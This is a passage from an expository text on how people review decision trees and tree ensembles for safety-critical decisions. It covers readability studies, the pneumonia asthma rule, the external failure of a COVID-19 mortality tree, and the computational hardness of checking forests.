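The reviewer should be able to see the tree while reviewing it, whatever its format. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people over 27,600 trials on wine quality and on whether mushrooms were edible, with six features for each. People predicted the AI's answer significantly less accurately when they had to remember a tree than when they could read it. They also did worse when asked to change a feature to get a different answer, which is the kind of question a safety reviewer needs to ask. The trees helped most with the mushrooms, while a list of weights worked better for the wine, where the features had a more linear effect.

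Together these studies support a limit of roughly ten leaves for a tree that somebody is supposed to check as a whole. The careful measurements stop at about that size, so they don't show that people fail with larger trees, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees. Most of the 30 trees that Izza and colleagues list from Interpretable AI, a tool meant to produce readable models, exceed this limit. Only five have 11 leaves or fewer, and the largest has 64.

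### Following a tree and noticing that it is wrong

Most of these results concern whether people can work out what a tree does, but a safety reviewer has to judge whether the tree should do it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), for example, warned participants in its user study that the models might not reflect reality, for instance because of spurious correlations, and asked them to "please ignore any such issues when answering questions". That is a sensible way to measure comprehension, but the purpose of a safety review is to find such issues.

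Someone who predicts a model's answers accurately may still not understand its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 study of explanations for time-series data rather than trees, 23 of the participants who received fully correct explanations predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers. Only 12 of those 23 could state the AI's rule correctly, while nine stated a wrong one and two saw no pattern. People who cannot state a rule are poorly placed to object to it, although some of these participants may only have struggled to put an abstract rule into words.

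Piltaver and colleagues' discovery questions come closest to fault-finding, since people had to spot something odd in the tree, such as a bird that cannot fly. They missed it more than a quarter of the time, even though the trees were small and about familiar animals, and they had been told there was something to find. A reviewer of a real model does not know whether it contains a fault, so the miss rate in practice could well be higher.

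People did much better when they had a specific statement to check. This suggests reviewers should write down what they expect before they open the tree. For the trip machine, an engineer might write that a machine above 90 degrees must stop, that more vibration must never turn a trip into a run, and that readings from a dead sensor must not be treated as signs of a healthy machine. Tree A meets the first two expectations but fails the third. Without the list, a reviewer could easily read rule A3, agree that a cool and steady machine should keep running, and miss the failure.

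A company can also measure how well its reviewers find faults. It can plant faults in copies of the tree, by reversing a test in one, moving a threshold in another and changing a leaf's answer in a third, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only six out of ten, their approval of the real tree is weak evidence that it has no faults.

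## Two medical cases of expert review

In practice, nobody plants the faults, and reviewers may or may not know enough to find them. Two models that predicted which hospital patients would die show both outcomes. In the 1990s, physicians recognised that a rule learned from pneumonia records was too dangerous to act on. In 2020, a small decision tree for COVID-19 patients agreed with medical knowledge at every step but predicted poorly in several other hospitals.

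### The pneumonia records

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. Some of those patients would have recovered safely at home, at lower cost and in more comfort. Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted a model that could identify such patients.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building a model to predict whether a pneumonia patient would die. The data covered 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record had 46 features, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

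The worst mistake would be to send home a patient who then died. The researchers therefore took the patients each model rated as lowest risk and counted how many had died. Among the safest 30% or so, fewer than 1.5% had died, whichever model was used. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whether the researchers took 10% of the patients or 60%.

Researchers often compare such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC about 0.02 higher for the neural network than for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

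The gap looked much wider on a second set of 2,287 patients, which included people treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported an AUC of 0.863 for the best neural network, 0.851 for a set of learned rules and 0.774 for logistic regression. The difference between the network and the rules was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with fewer training records, so its low score may be an artifact of how the researchers selected its features.

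### The asthma rule

One of the methods learned if-then rules, such as one that predicted survival for a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. Caruana, who worked on the neural networks, recalled that the rule-learning method also produced an unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues described the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). Neither that paper nor the 1997 comparison prints the asthma rule, so the story depends on an account that Caruana and colleagues published about two decades later.

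The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 patients with asthma all receive intensive care and 50 (5%) die, compared with 11% of other patients. A model trained on these records predicts a low risk for patients with asthma. If the hospital then sends the next 1,000 such patients home and 200 die, the policy has caused 150 more deaths than intensive care would have, even though the prediction was accurate for the patients in the records.

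Whether the rule is a mistake depends on its use. Caruana pointed out that an insurer estimating the cost of future care would be right to keep it, because patients with asthma do survive more often under the treatment they get. A reviewer therefore can't judge whether the rule is safe without knowing what decision it will inform.

Cooper and colleagues had already noted in 1997 that using their predictions required assuming that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues gave a similar warning, because every patient in the data had been in hospital. These warnings were general, but doctors could use the asthma rule to identify a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was false.

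Testing on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same treatment. In the 2005 study, for example, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and only five of them had died or suffered another dire outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and nobody knows how those patients would have fared at home.

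### Why the team set the neural network aside

The team hoped to run a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate because of its accuracy. Caruana and colleagues explain that if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the network had certainly learned it too. They knew how to fix that, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they were more worried about what else might need fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned, without anyone noticing, that pregnancy lowers risk.

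The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its developers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Later in the project, the 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, argued for seeking the most accurate model possible rather than putting readability first. It estimated that its neural network could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year by reducing admissions. The estimate assumes that low-risk patients would do as well at home as they had in hospital, an assumption the asthma rule had called into question.

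The rules may also have been harder to repair than Caruana and colleagues suggest. They call the rule-based system modular and say that dangerous rules were easy to recognise and remove, but the learner in the 1997 study produced 738 rules, and the final models used between 90 and 427 of them. When several rules applied to one patient, the model combined their votes and gave stronger rules more weight, so deleting the asthma rule would remove only one vote. A 22-year-old with asthma and enough oxygen in the blood would still match the rule for young patients, and the model might still recommend home treatment. To prevent this, the team would have needed a requirement on the whole rule set, such as "never classify a patient with asthma as low risk".

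### What the rules had missed

Some twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive tree model on the same 14,199 records. Such a model adds up a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and an expert can inspect each curve and term. On these records, the model was readable without being less accurate than the alternatives. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, 0.849 for a boosted ensemble and 0.843 for logistic regression.

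The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do too. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. These patients, too, probably reached a doctor sooner and received more aggressive treatment. Caruana believes the 1990s neural network had learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but the rule learner had not, so nobody knew about them at the time. If the team had corrected the network for asthma alone and then used it, some patients with heart disease might have gone home when they needed hospital care.

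This seriously limits the use of a readable model to check another model. The rules gave the team good reason to distrust the network but could not reveal all its faults.

The curves also revealed oddities in the records. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was 0, because the database used 0 both for normal values and for missing ones. The records contained no rates between 40 and 120. As with the disconnected sensor in the review of tree A, the model treats a reading of 0 as a sign of health, and only someone who knows how the data were collected can tell when that is wrong.

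An expert can correct the additive model by setting the effect of asthma to zero or by redrawing that effect so that asthma raises the risk. The records cannot show how much the risk should rise, because they contain no patients who stayed at home. Caruana warns that removing features like asthma before training does not solve the problem, probably because other features, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information.

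### A small tree for COVID-19

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used blood samples from 485 patients in the Wuhan region. They ranked the blood measurements with boosted trees, kept three, and trained a single tree on those. They reported that the three measurements could predict more than ten days ahead, with over 90% accuracy, whether a patient would die. They also suggested a simple rule for finding the patients at highest risk.

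The first measurement is lactic dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. The second is C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation. The third is the share of white blood cells that are lymphocytes, which tends to fall in severe cases. *COVID19 Mortality Risk Yan*, the software company Trisotech's version of the preprint's tree, gives the thresholds and the share of patients in each leaf who died.

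| If | Patients who died |
|---|---|
| LDH at least 365 units per litre | 98% |
| LDH below 365 and CRP below 41.2 mg per litre | 0% |
| LDH below 365, CRP at least 41.2 and lymphocytes above 14.7% | 25% |
| LDH below 365, CRP at least 41.2 and lymphocytes at most 14.7% | 85% |

This tree would do well in most of the review described in the previous section. It has only four leaves, and each test points in the direction a doctor would expect. Yan and colleagues noted that the role of LDH fits medical knowledge, since high levels accompany tissue damage in lung diseases such as pneumonia. Only the last rule looks strange, because it seems to count a low LDH as a reason to predict death. That condition is redundant, since the tree also predicts death whenever LDH is high.

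### Thirteen deaths

The evidence for the reported accuracy is weak. Only 13 of the 110 patients in the test set died, so a rule that predicted survival for everyone would have been right 88% of the time. Even predicting all 13 deaths would be weak evidence of accuracy, because by the calculation applied earlier to rule A2, a tree that misses 21% of deaths would still predict all 13 about one time in twenty.

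A later reanalysis tested how much the tree depended on the patients it had learned from. The researchers retrained it 1,000 times, each time on a random 70% of 351 patients, and tested every version on the same 110 people. Precision, the share of predicted deaths that happened, ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 and averaged 0.70. Recall, the share of actual deaths that the tree predicted, ranged from 0.62 to 1 and averaged 0.86. The tree with the lowest recall missed five of the 13 deaths. All 1,000 trees used the same three markers, so a doctor might well have found most of them equally sensible.

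The test was also easier than the task a hospital would face. Doctors deciding whom to treat first have only early blood samples, but the test used each patient's latest complete sample, and by then many survivors were recovering. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, split the patients in the same Wuhan data at the median LDH. The group with lower LDH had a 9% death rate when the split used the first sample after admission, and no deaths when it used the last sample before discharge or death.

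### The tree in other hospitals

*Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) applied the tree to published data from China, the Netherlands and France. The French patients were in intensive care. For comparison, the study also used age alone to predict deaths.

| | Wuhan | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths the tree predicted | 144 of 154 | 53 of 61 | 39 of 42 |
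| Survivors for whom it predicted death | 38 of 190 | 147 of 244 | 61 of 74 |
| Median LDH of survivors | 251 | 314 | 389 |
| AUC of the tree | 0.868 | 0.633 | 0.552 |
| AUC of age alone | 0.833 | 0.775 | 0.645 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published rates. The paper labels those rates sensitivity and specificity, but they are consistent with the AUCs only if they are the shares of predicted survivals and predicted deaths that were correct. The Wuhan column overstates the tree's accuracy because, with 154 deaths, most of the patients in it must come from the training data.

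The tree still correctly predicted most of the deaths in Europe, but it also predicted death for most of the survivors. In the French data it predicted death for 100 of 116 patients, which is of little help to a doctor deciding who needs attention first.

The LDH row explains much of this. The threshold of 365 lies between the typical values in Wuhan for survivors (251) and for patients who died (558). In French intensive care, more than half of the survivors were above 365. The top leaf therefore held at least 37 survivors and at most 42 patients who died, so its death rate was at most 53%, not 98%. Patients who died still had higher LDH levels than survivors, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

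Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID-19-associated mortality*, found a similar pattern in 20 critically ill Italian patients. All three kinds of marker varied widely from day to day and were often abnormal in people who survived. A single abnormal reading could therefore put a survivor in the wrong leaf.

Another cause is that a smaller share of patients died in the Netherlands than in Wuhan (20% against 45%), which makes false alarms more common even if the tree works equally well. In the Wuhan column, 79% of the predicted deaths were correct. With the same error rates, the tree would have flagged about 57 Dutch patients who died and 49 who survived, so 54% of its predicted deaths would have been correct, but the actual figure was 27%. The lower death rate accounts for roughly half of the drop, and the tree's poorer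 ability to distinguish patients who died from those who survived accounts for the rest.

Age alone did better than the tree in both European datasets, although the difference in the small French one was not statistically significant. The comparison slightly favors age, because a graded quantity can rank patients more finely than a yes-or-no answer. Still, a reviewer could have asked why the tree ignores age. In Ferreira's analysis of the Wuhan data, 60% of patients aged 62 or over with LDH below that group's median of 470 died, compared with 36% of younger patients with LDH above their group's median of 232.5. An older patient with an LDH of 300 is therefore in a group with a much higher death rate than a younger patient with the same LDH, but the tree treats them alike.

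Ferreira cites the Dutch and French studies, and one from the United States, as evidence that the tree has limited performance on outside data, and suggests that overfitting may be one reason. The US study's title refers to the tree's "limited clinical utility".

Results from India were more mixed. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tree correctly predicted death or survival for 88% of 120 patients, but severity for only 65%. High accuracy does not establish how many of the deaths the tree caught, as the Wuhan test set shows. The researchers were more worried about the errors on severity, because severity determines what care a patient will need. They concluded that such models may be specific to a population and trained their own, in which age was one of the most important features.

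### What knowledge can catch

The two cases call for different checks. The asthma rule made correct predictions on held-out records from the same hospitals, so testing on those records would not have exposed it. Recognizing the problem required people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Knowledge of the disease was little help with the COVID-19 tree, because doctors know that a high LDH is a bad sign but have no particular reason to expect a threshold of 365. Only testing the tree on patients from elsewhere could show that the threshold was wrong.

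An expert's approval is therefore better evidence about the direction of a rule than about its threshold. It is also better evidence about the conditions in a tree than about what the tree leaves out, since nothing in the tree shows that a feature such as age is missing. Before opening the tree, reviewers should write down their expectations, including which features ought to matter. They should also ask when each measurement was taken and on whom.

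The COVID-19 tree's simplicity did help once it was public. The model has only three thresholds, so teams in other countries could apply it to their own patients without special software, and comparing the survivors' typical LDH with the threshold of 365 is enough to see much of what went wrong. A hospital considering such a tree can do the same with a few hundred of its own past patients before relying on it. It should use blood samples from the time when doctors would have to decide, and count the deaths the tree misses separately from the survivors it flags.

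## Why reading every tree does not check the forest

The COVID-19 tree had only three thresholds, but ensembles are far larger. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives an example that predicts household income using a US survey of 4,000 people. A single tree with four leaves, which can be described in four sentences, explained 28% of the variation in income among new respondents. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees of depth 6 explained 55%, but each of its trees has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so the ensemble has up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules.

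A reviewer could read all 32,000 rules without a mistake and still not know what the ensemble does. This is a more serious problem than the time the review would take. At one minute per rule, it would take 533 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. That is expensive, but the owner of a dangerous machine might well pay for it, and there are ways to extract a short list of rules that predicts nearly as well as the full ensemble.

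### Breiman's grades

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. As an example, he described showing a group of Colorado judges a large tree from a study of delays in criminal trials. One split separated out District N, where cases took longer, and Breiman overheard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had understood the tree and connected it with local knowledge, but the split did not show whose fault the delays were.

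Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction but wrote that "on interpretability, they rate an F". He compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all of them. The gain varied a lot, with the error rate falling from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diagnosing diabetes.

Breiman's advice to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model is questionable for safety-critical decisions. In the diabetes data, the forest avoids about one error in every 90 cases, but the hospital gives up a model its doctors could read. It seems better to measure the gain in accuracy on one's own data before accepting the forest's poor interpretability.

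Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability because of the "tangled web" behind a vote of 100 trees. But even with only three trees, someone can read every tree and still miss how the forest behaves.

### What the vote does to a rule

In the trip example, tree A always votes to trip when v is above 7, but at T = 70 and v = 10 the other two trees outvote it. A reviewer who correctly identifies this rule in tree A therefore cannot conclude that the machine will always trip when v is above 7.

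Checking the 12 cells shows what the forest actually does. It trips in three situations:

- T is above 90.
- T is above 85 and v is above 5.
- T is above 80 and v is above 7.

The first of these is rule A1. The other two do not appear in any tree, so an engineer could approve all eight rules without seeing two of the three conditions that stop the machine.

Voting can also hide a fault in one tree. Suppose someone accidentally reverses tree C, so that it trips when T is at most 85. Trees A and B agree in eight of the 12 cells, so C's vote doesn't affect the result there. In the other four cells C decides the result, and the forest's answer is now wrong. In one of them, where T is above 90 and v is at most 5, a very hot machine that isn't shaking would keep running. The fault is easy to see in tree C, but its effect on the forest depends on the other two trees.

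The problem is worse in a real forest. Training is designed to make the trees differ, so many of them will contain odd rules that the vote is supposed to cancel. A careful reviewer of 500 trees may find hundreds of suspicious rules and have no way to tell by reading them which ones matter.

### Properties that do carry over

Some properties of the individual trees carry over to the forest's vote. If every tree gives the same answer throughout a region, so does the forest. For example, all three trip trees vote to run when T is at most 80 and v is at most 7. It is also enough for the same majority of trees to agree throughout the region, as trees A and C do above 90 degrees.

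Monotonicity also carries over from the trees to the forest. None of the three trees switches from trip to run as temperature or vibration rises. The number of votes to trip therefore can't fall when either reading rises, so the forest can't switch from trip to run either. The same holds for boosted trees, because a sum can't fall if none of its terms falls. One check can then cover many inputs. If a monotone forest trips at T = 91 with no vibration, it trips at every temperature from 91 up, whatever the vibration.

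But a forest does not always have the properties that all its trees share. Suppose a machine has three alarms, and each of three trees votes to stop it when its own alarm is on. Each tree alone would stop the machine on a single alarm, but the forest would not, because one alarm produces only one of the three votes.

The forest can also meet a requirement that one of its trees breaks. Tree A sometimes trips at temperatures below 80, which might cause needless shutdowns, but the forest never trips below 80. So whether a single tree meets a requirement does not show whether the forest does.

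### A boosted tree read alone

Boosted trees are even harder to judge one at a time, because each one corrects those before it. Suppose the first 50 trees give machines between 85 and 100 degrees a total score of 0.7, which is about right. They give machines above 100 degrees 1.3, but the data support only 1.1. Tree 51 might then contain the rule "if T is above 100, subtract 0.2".

With this rule, the total still rises with temperature, from 0.7 to 1.1, and removing the rule would make the model less accurate. But an engineer reading it would probably object, because it seems to treat extreme heat as a sign of safety. Conversely, a rule that adds 0.2 for high temperatures looks sensible, even though earlier trees may have subtracted 0.5 for the same machines. The number in a late tree can only be interpreted relative to the total from the trees before it.

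### Counting combinations of leaves

Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and those leaves together determine the ensemble's answer. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) calls such a combination an output configuration. To be sure what an ensemble can do, one has to consider these combinations. Three eight-leaf trees have 24 rules and at most 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. A hundred such trees have 800 rules but up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

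The trip forest has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, but not all of them can occur. For example, A1 needs a temperature above 90 and C2 needs one of at most 85, so no machine can reach both. Ruling out all such conflicts leaves ten combinations.

| Leaves reached | Temperature | Vibration | Votes to trip | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, C1 | above 90 | at most 5 | 2 | trip |
| A1, B3, C1 | above 90 | above 5 | 3 | trip |
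| A2, B3, C1 | 85 to 90 | above 7 | 3 | trip |
| A3, B3, C1 | 85 to 90 | 5 to 7 | 2 | trip |
| A3, B1, C1 | 85 to 90 | at most 5 | 1 | run |
| A2, B3, C2 | 80 to 85 | above 7 | 2 | trip |
| A3, B3, C2 | 80 to 85 | 5 to 7 | 1 | run |
| A2, B2, C2 | at most 80 | above 7 | 1 | run |
| A3, B2, C2 | at most 80 | 5 to 7 | 0 | run |
| A3, B1, C2 | at most 85 | at most 5 | 0 | run |

The trees are unanimous in only four of the ten rows.

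*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) turns the search for possible combinations of leaves into a graph problem. Each leaf is a point in the graph, and two leaves from different trees are joined if some input can reach both. A combination can occur exactly when all its leaves are joined to one another. Checking pairs is enough because each leaf covers a box of inputs, and if every two boxes overlap, they all share a common region.

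The paper also gives an upper limit on the time an exact check takes. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the limit is proportional to nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. If a hundred trees of eight leaves use only two features, the second figure is 1,600², or about 2.6 million, which is easy for a computer. With twenty features, it is about 10⁶⁴. A large forest can therefore be checked exactly if it uses very few features, but most models people want to use have more.

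### How hard the questions are

These counts show that one obvious method is slow, but they do not rule out a faster one. Ruling that out requires complexity theory, which studies how the time to solve a problem must grow with its size. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory to compare one tree with an ensemble on five questions that someone might ask about a single decision.

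The third column gives the answer to each question for the trip forest at T = 95 and v = 3, where the machine stops. Temperatures are assumed to be spread evenly from 20 to 120 and vibrations from 0 to 10, independently of each other.

| Question | Short name | Trip forest | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a given set of feature values fix the answer? | Check a sufficient reason | Yes, for temperature alone | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
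| How few features must change to alter the answer? | Minimum change | One (temperature) | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How few feature values are enough to fix the answer? | Minimum sufficient reason | One (temperature) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some values fixed, how often does the answer stay the same? | Count completions | 30%, with v fixed at 3 | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| How much did each feature contribute? | Shapley value | 0.68 for temperature, −0.02 for vibration | Polynomial | #P-hard |

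A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's answer from learning that feature, taken over every order in which the features can be learned. If a trip counts as 1 and a run as 0, the average answer over all machines is 0.34, and learning that T = 95 raises it to 1. If v = 3 is already known, the average is 0.30, and learning the temperature raises it to 1. The increases are 0.66 and 0.70, so the temperature's Shapley value is 0.68. With two features there are only two orders to average over, but with twenty there are more than 10¹⁸.

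"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes large models manageable. Nobody knows a method that is always this fast for the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, and none exists unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to confirm once somebody finds the solution, while for a coNP-complete problem the "no" answers are easy to confirm. For example, a single counterexample proves that temperature does not fix the answer, but if temperature does fix it, there may be no quick way to be sure.

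The other two classes are probably even harder. To find a minimum sufficient reason in an ensemble, a program has to search through sets of features, and checking even one set is coNP-complete. The #P problems require counting solutions, not just deciding whether one exists.

Four of the five questions are easy to answer for a single tree because a program can check its leaves one by one. For an ensemble, the program has to find a combination of leaves from different trees. The fifth question, finding a minimum sufficient reason, is hard even for a single tree.

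### From logical formulas to forests

The proofs work by showing that a forest can represent any logical formula of a certain kind. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) give a simple construction in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*. They start with a formula made of groups of conditions, with the groups joined by "or", such as the three situations in which the trip forest stops the machine. For each group, they build one tree that votes to trip only if all the conditions in that group hold. They then add trees that always vote to trip, one fewer than the number of groups.

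In this example, there are three trees plus the two constant trees, so three votes are a majority. If any group of conditions holds, its tree and the two constant trees supply the three votes needed to trip the machine. If none holds, there are only two votes and the machine runs. The forest therefore trips the machine exactly when the formula is true.

Deciding whether such a formula is true for every input is coNP-complete. A fast way to tell whether any given forest always trips would also solve that problem quickly. Whether a forest always trips is the first question in the table with no feature values fixed.

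Bassan and colleagues extended the construction to the other questions. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) had already stated the result for minimum sufficient reasons in random forests, but Bassan and colleagues found a gap in the proof and gave a different proof. Their results cover majority votes and weighted sums, so they apply to both random forests and boosted trees.

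Checking the forest stays hard even when every tree is small. The formula problem is still hard when each group has at most three conditions, and the matching trees then have at most three tests and four leaves, so anyone could read one in a few seconds. Yet unless P = NP, no reviewer, however skilled, could read the trees one at a time and combine the findings in polynomial time to determine reliably whether the forest could fail to trip. A procedure that did this would also solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time.

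Joining the parts by "or", as Nusser and co-authors did, does not help either, because finding out whether many rules leave a gap is just as hard. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) similarly reports a stark contrast between decision trees and the seemingly simpler rule sets and rule lists. Rewriting a forest as rules may therefore not make it easy to check.

### Few large trees or many small ones

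Reducing the number of trees helps. Bassan and colleagues show that four of the five questions take polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, because a program can go through the combinations of leaves. The exception is again the minimum sufficient reason. A program can still quickly find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, though there may be a shorter one. Trees are unusual in this respect. An ensemble of two linear models, which each compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off, is already hard.

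The exponent still grows with the number of trees, so there have to be very few of them. With 800 leaves in total, a hundred trees of eight leaves have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, while four trees of 200 leaves have at most 200⁴ = 1.6 billion, which a computer can go through. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend fewer, deeper trees to people who want explanations they can compute.

This conflicts with what human readers need. The evidence on readability supported a limit of about ten leaves, so people can read each of the hundred small trees but not the four large ones. Bassan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a computer can produce explanations efficiently, and by that definition a single tree with 10,000 leaves is highly interpretable. A developer has to decide whether a person or a program will check the model, because different models suit each.

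### What this means for a real forest

This hardness result concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no method is fast on every possible forest, but a particular forest may still be easy to check. The proof uses forests in which almost half the trees ignore the input, and a learning algorithm is unlikely to produce such forests. Trained trees tend to reuse the same few informative features, which rules out many combinations of leaves.

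Experiments differ on whether analysis of a whole forest is practical. Izza and Marques-Silva found sufficient reasons for forests of 100 trees in less than a second on average for all but three of 32 data sets, though the problem is hard in theory. But *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) reports that checking robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input can alter the answer, does not scale to large ordinary ensembles. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a special kind of forest for which a robustness check takes little longer than reading through the trees, even in the worst case, although the same problem is NP-complete for forests in general.

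Another option is to explain a model's overall behaviour instead of single decisions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that a program can find some explanations of this kind in polynomial time, even for tree ensembles, if it only has to consider a fixed set of records. But a safety requirement usually also has to hold for unrecorded inputs, such as a reading of 0 from a disconnected sensor, and an explanation based on past records does not guarantee anything about those.

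Hardness affects how long a proof takes, but if a sound solver finishes and finds no counterexample, the requirement holds for the forest as encoded. If the solver runs out of time, the requirement remains undecided, and the developer should not treat the timeout as even weak evidence of safety. It makes sense to try the solver on a forest of realistic size before promising an assessor a proof, and to allow extra time after retraining, since the new forest may take much longer to check than the old one.

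## Training a model that stays easy to check

A developer who doubts that anyone could read a forest, or prove much about it in time, can instead train a model that is easier to check. The options range from a single small tree that a person can check completely to a forest that nobody could read but a program can check in seconds. All of them limit what the training algorithm may build, so the developer has to consider how much accuracy is lost.

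### Searching for the best small tree

A greedy algorithm never revisits a split, so a small tree grown greedily may be worse than the best tree of the same size. An exact search finds the best one, but it needs a definition of "best". *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) scores each tree as follows:

score = share of training cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

The developer chooses λ, the price of a leaf, and the program looks for the tree with the lowest score.

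Tree A from the trip example gets 13 of its 400 training cases wrong and has three leaves. If λ is 0.01, its score is 0.0325 + 0.03 = 0.0625. Without the vibration test, it would have two leaves but let six more failing machines run. Its score would then be 0.0475 + 0.02 = 0.0675, so the test is worth including. If λ is 0.02, the test is not worth including, because the score is 0.0925 with it and 0.0875 without it.

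There are far too many possible trees to score one by one. The program uses a method called branch and bound, which rules out whole families of trees at once. With λ = 0.01 and 400 cases, it can reason like this:

- Tree A scores 0.0625, so no tree with seven or more leaves can beat it. Seven leaves cost 0.07 even if the tree makes no errors.
- It is pointless to split a group of fewer than eight cases. A single leaf already gets at least half of them right, so the split would correct fewer than four cases, and an extra leaf costs as much as four errors.
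- Different orders of tests can produce the same leaves, so the program needs to consider each set of leaves only once.

The program can also reject a tree before finishing it, as *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) explains. Suppose it tries vibration as the first test and calculates that the branch for shaking machines must add at least 0.030 to the score and the other branch at least 0.035. Every tree that starts with this test then scores at least 0.065, so the program drops them all if it has already found a tree with a lower score.

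When the search ends, the developer has a proof that no tree scores better on the training cases. The proof does not cover new cases, so a tree that was optimal for the Wuhan patients could still have failed in France. The score also treats a missed breakdown and a needless shutdown as equally bad. This is rarely right for a safety-critical decision, so the developer should give the worse error more weight.

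The main cost is time. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that methods that explicitly aim for sparse models take significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". Two shortcuts reduce it:

- *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses an ensemble to guess how good a small tree could possibly be on each group of cases. A wrong guess can make the program discard the best tree.
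- *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) searches thoroughly near the root, where a bad split does the most damage, and greedily near the leaves.

Neither is guaranteed to find the best tree, but this matters little to a reviewer, because the tree is just as readable and needs the same tests on new data.

### Rudin's argument and where it fails

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models of this kind for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) restates her argument that an explanation produced afterwards may not match how the model reached its answer. Rudin added that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model.

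Rudin argued that a readable model need not be less accurate, because for many data sets a large number of quite different models predict about equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large, at least one of its models is probably simple. The pneumonia study fits this argument, since its eight methods did about equally well.

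A Rashomon set also lets a safety engineer choose among trees that do about as well as the best one. The engineer can pick one that trips at 88 degrees instead of 90, or one that uses a feature experts consider essential. But two models that are each right 95% of the time may disagree on as many as 10% of cases, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one.

The assumption that a simple model will be among the good ones may not hold for a given dataset. In the survey of household income, the boosted ensemble explained about twice as much of the variation as the small tree. In a malware experiment described below, a forest of 101 trees was right 98% of the time, while a forest of 25 shallower trees was right 88% of the time. When the gap is that large, insisting on a readable tree means many more wrong decisions, some of which may hurt people. It is sensible to train both kinds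 of model and measure the difference before choosing.

### Hundreds of trees as a few curves

Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis treat the interpretability of ensembles as a matter of degree, and additive tree models are near the readable end. These are boosted ensembles in which each tree may use only one feature, or in some cases two. The trees for one feature add up to a single curve, and the model's total is

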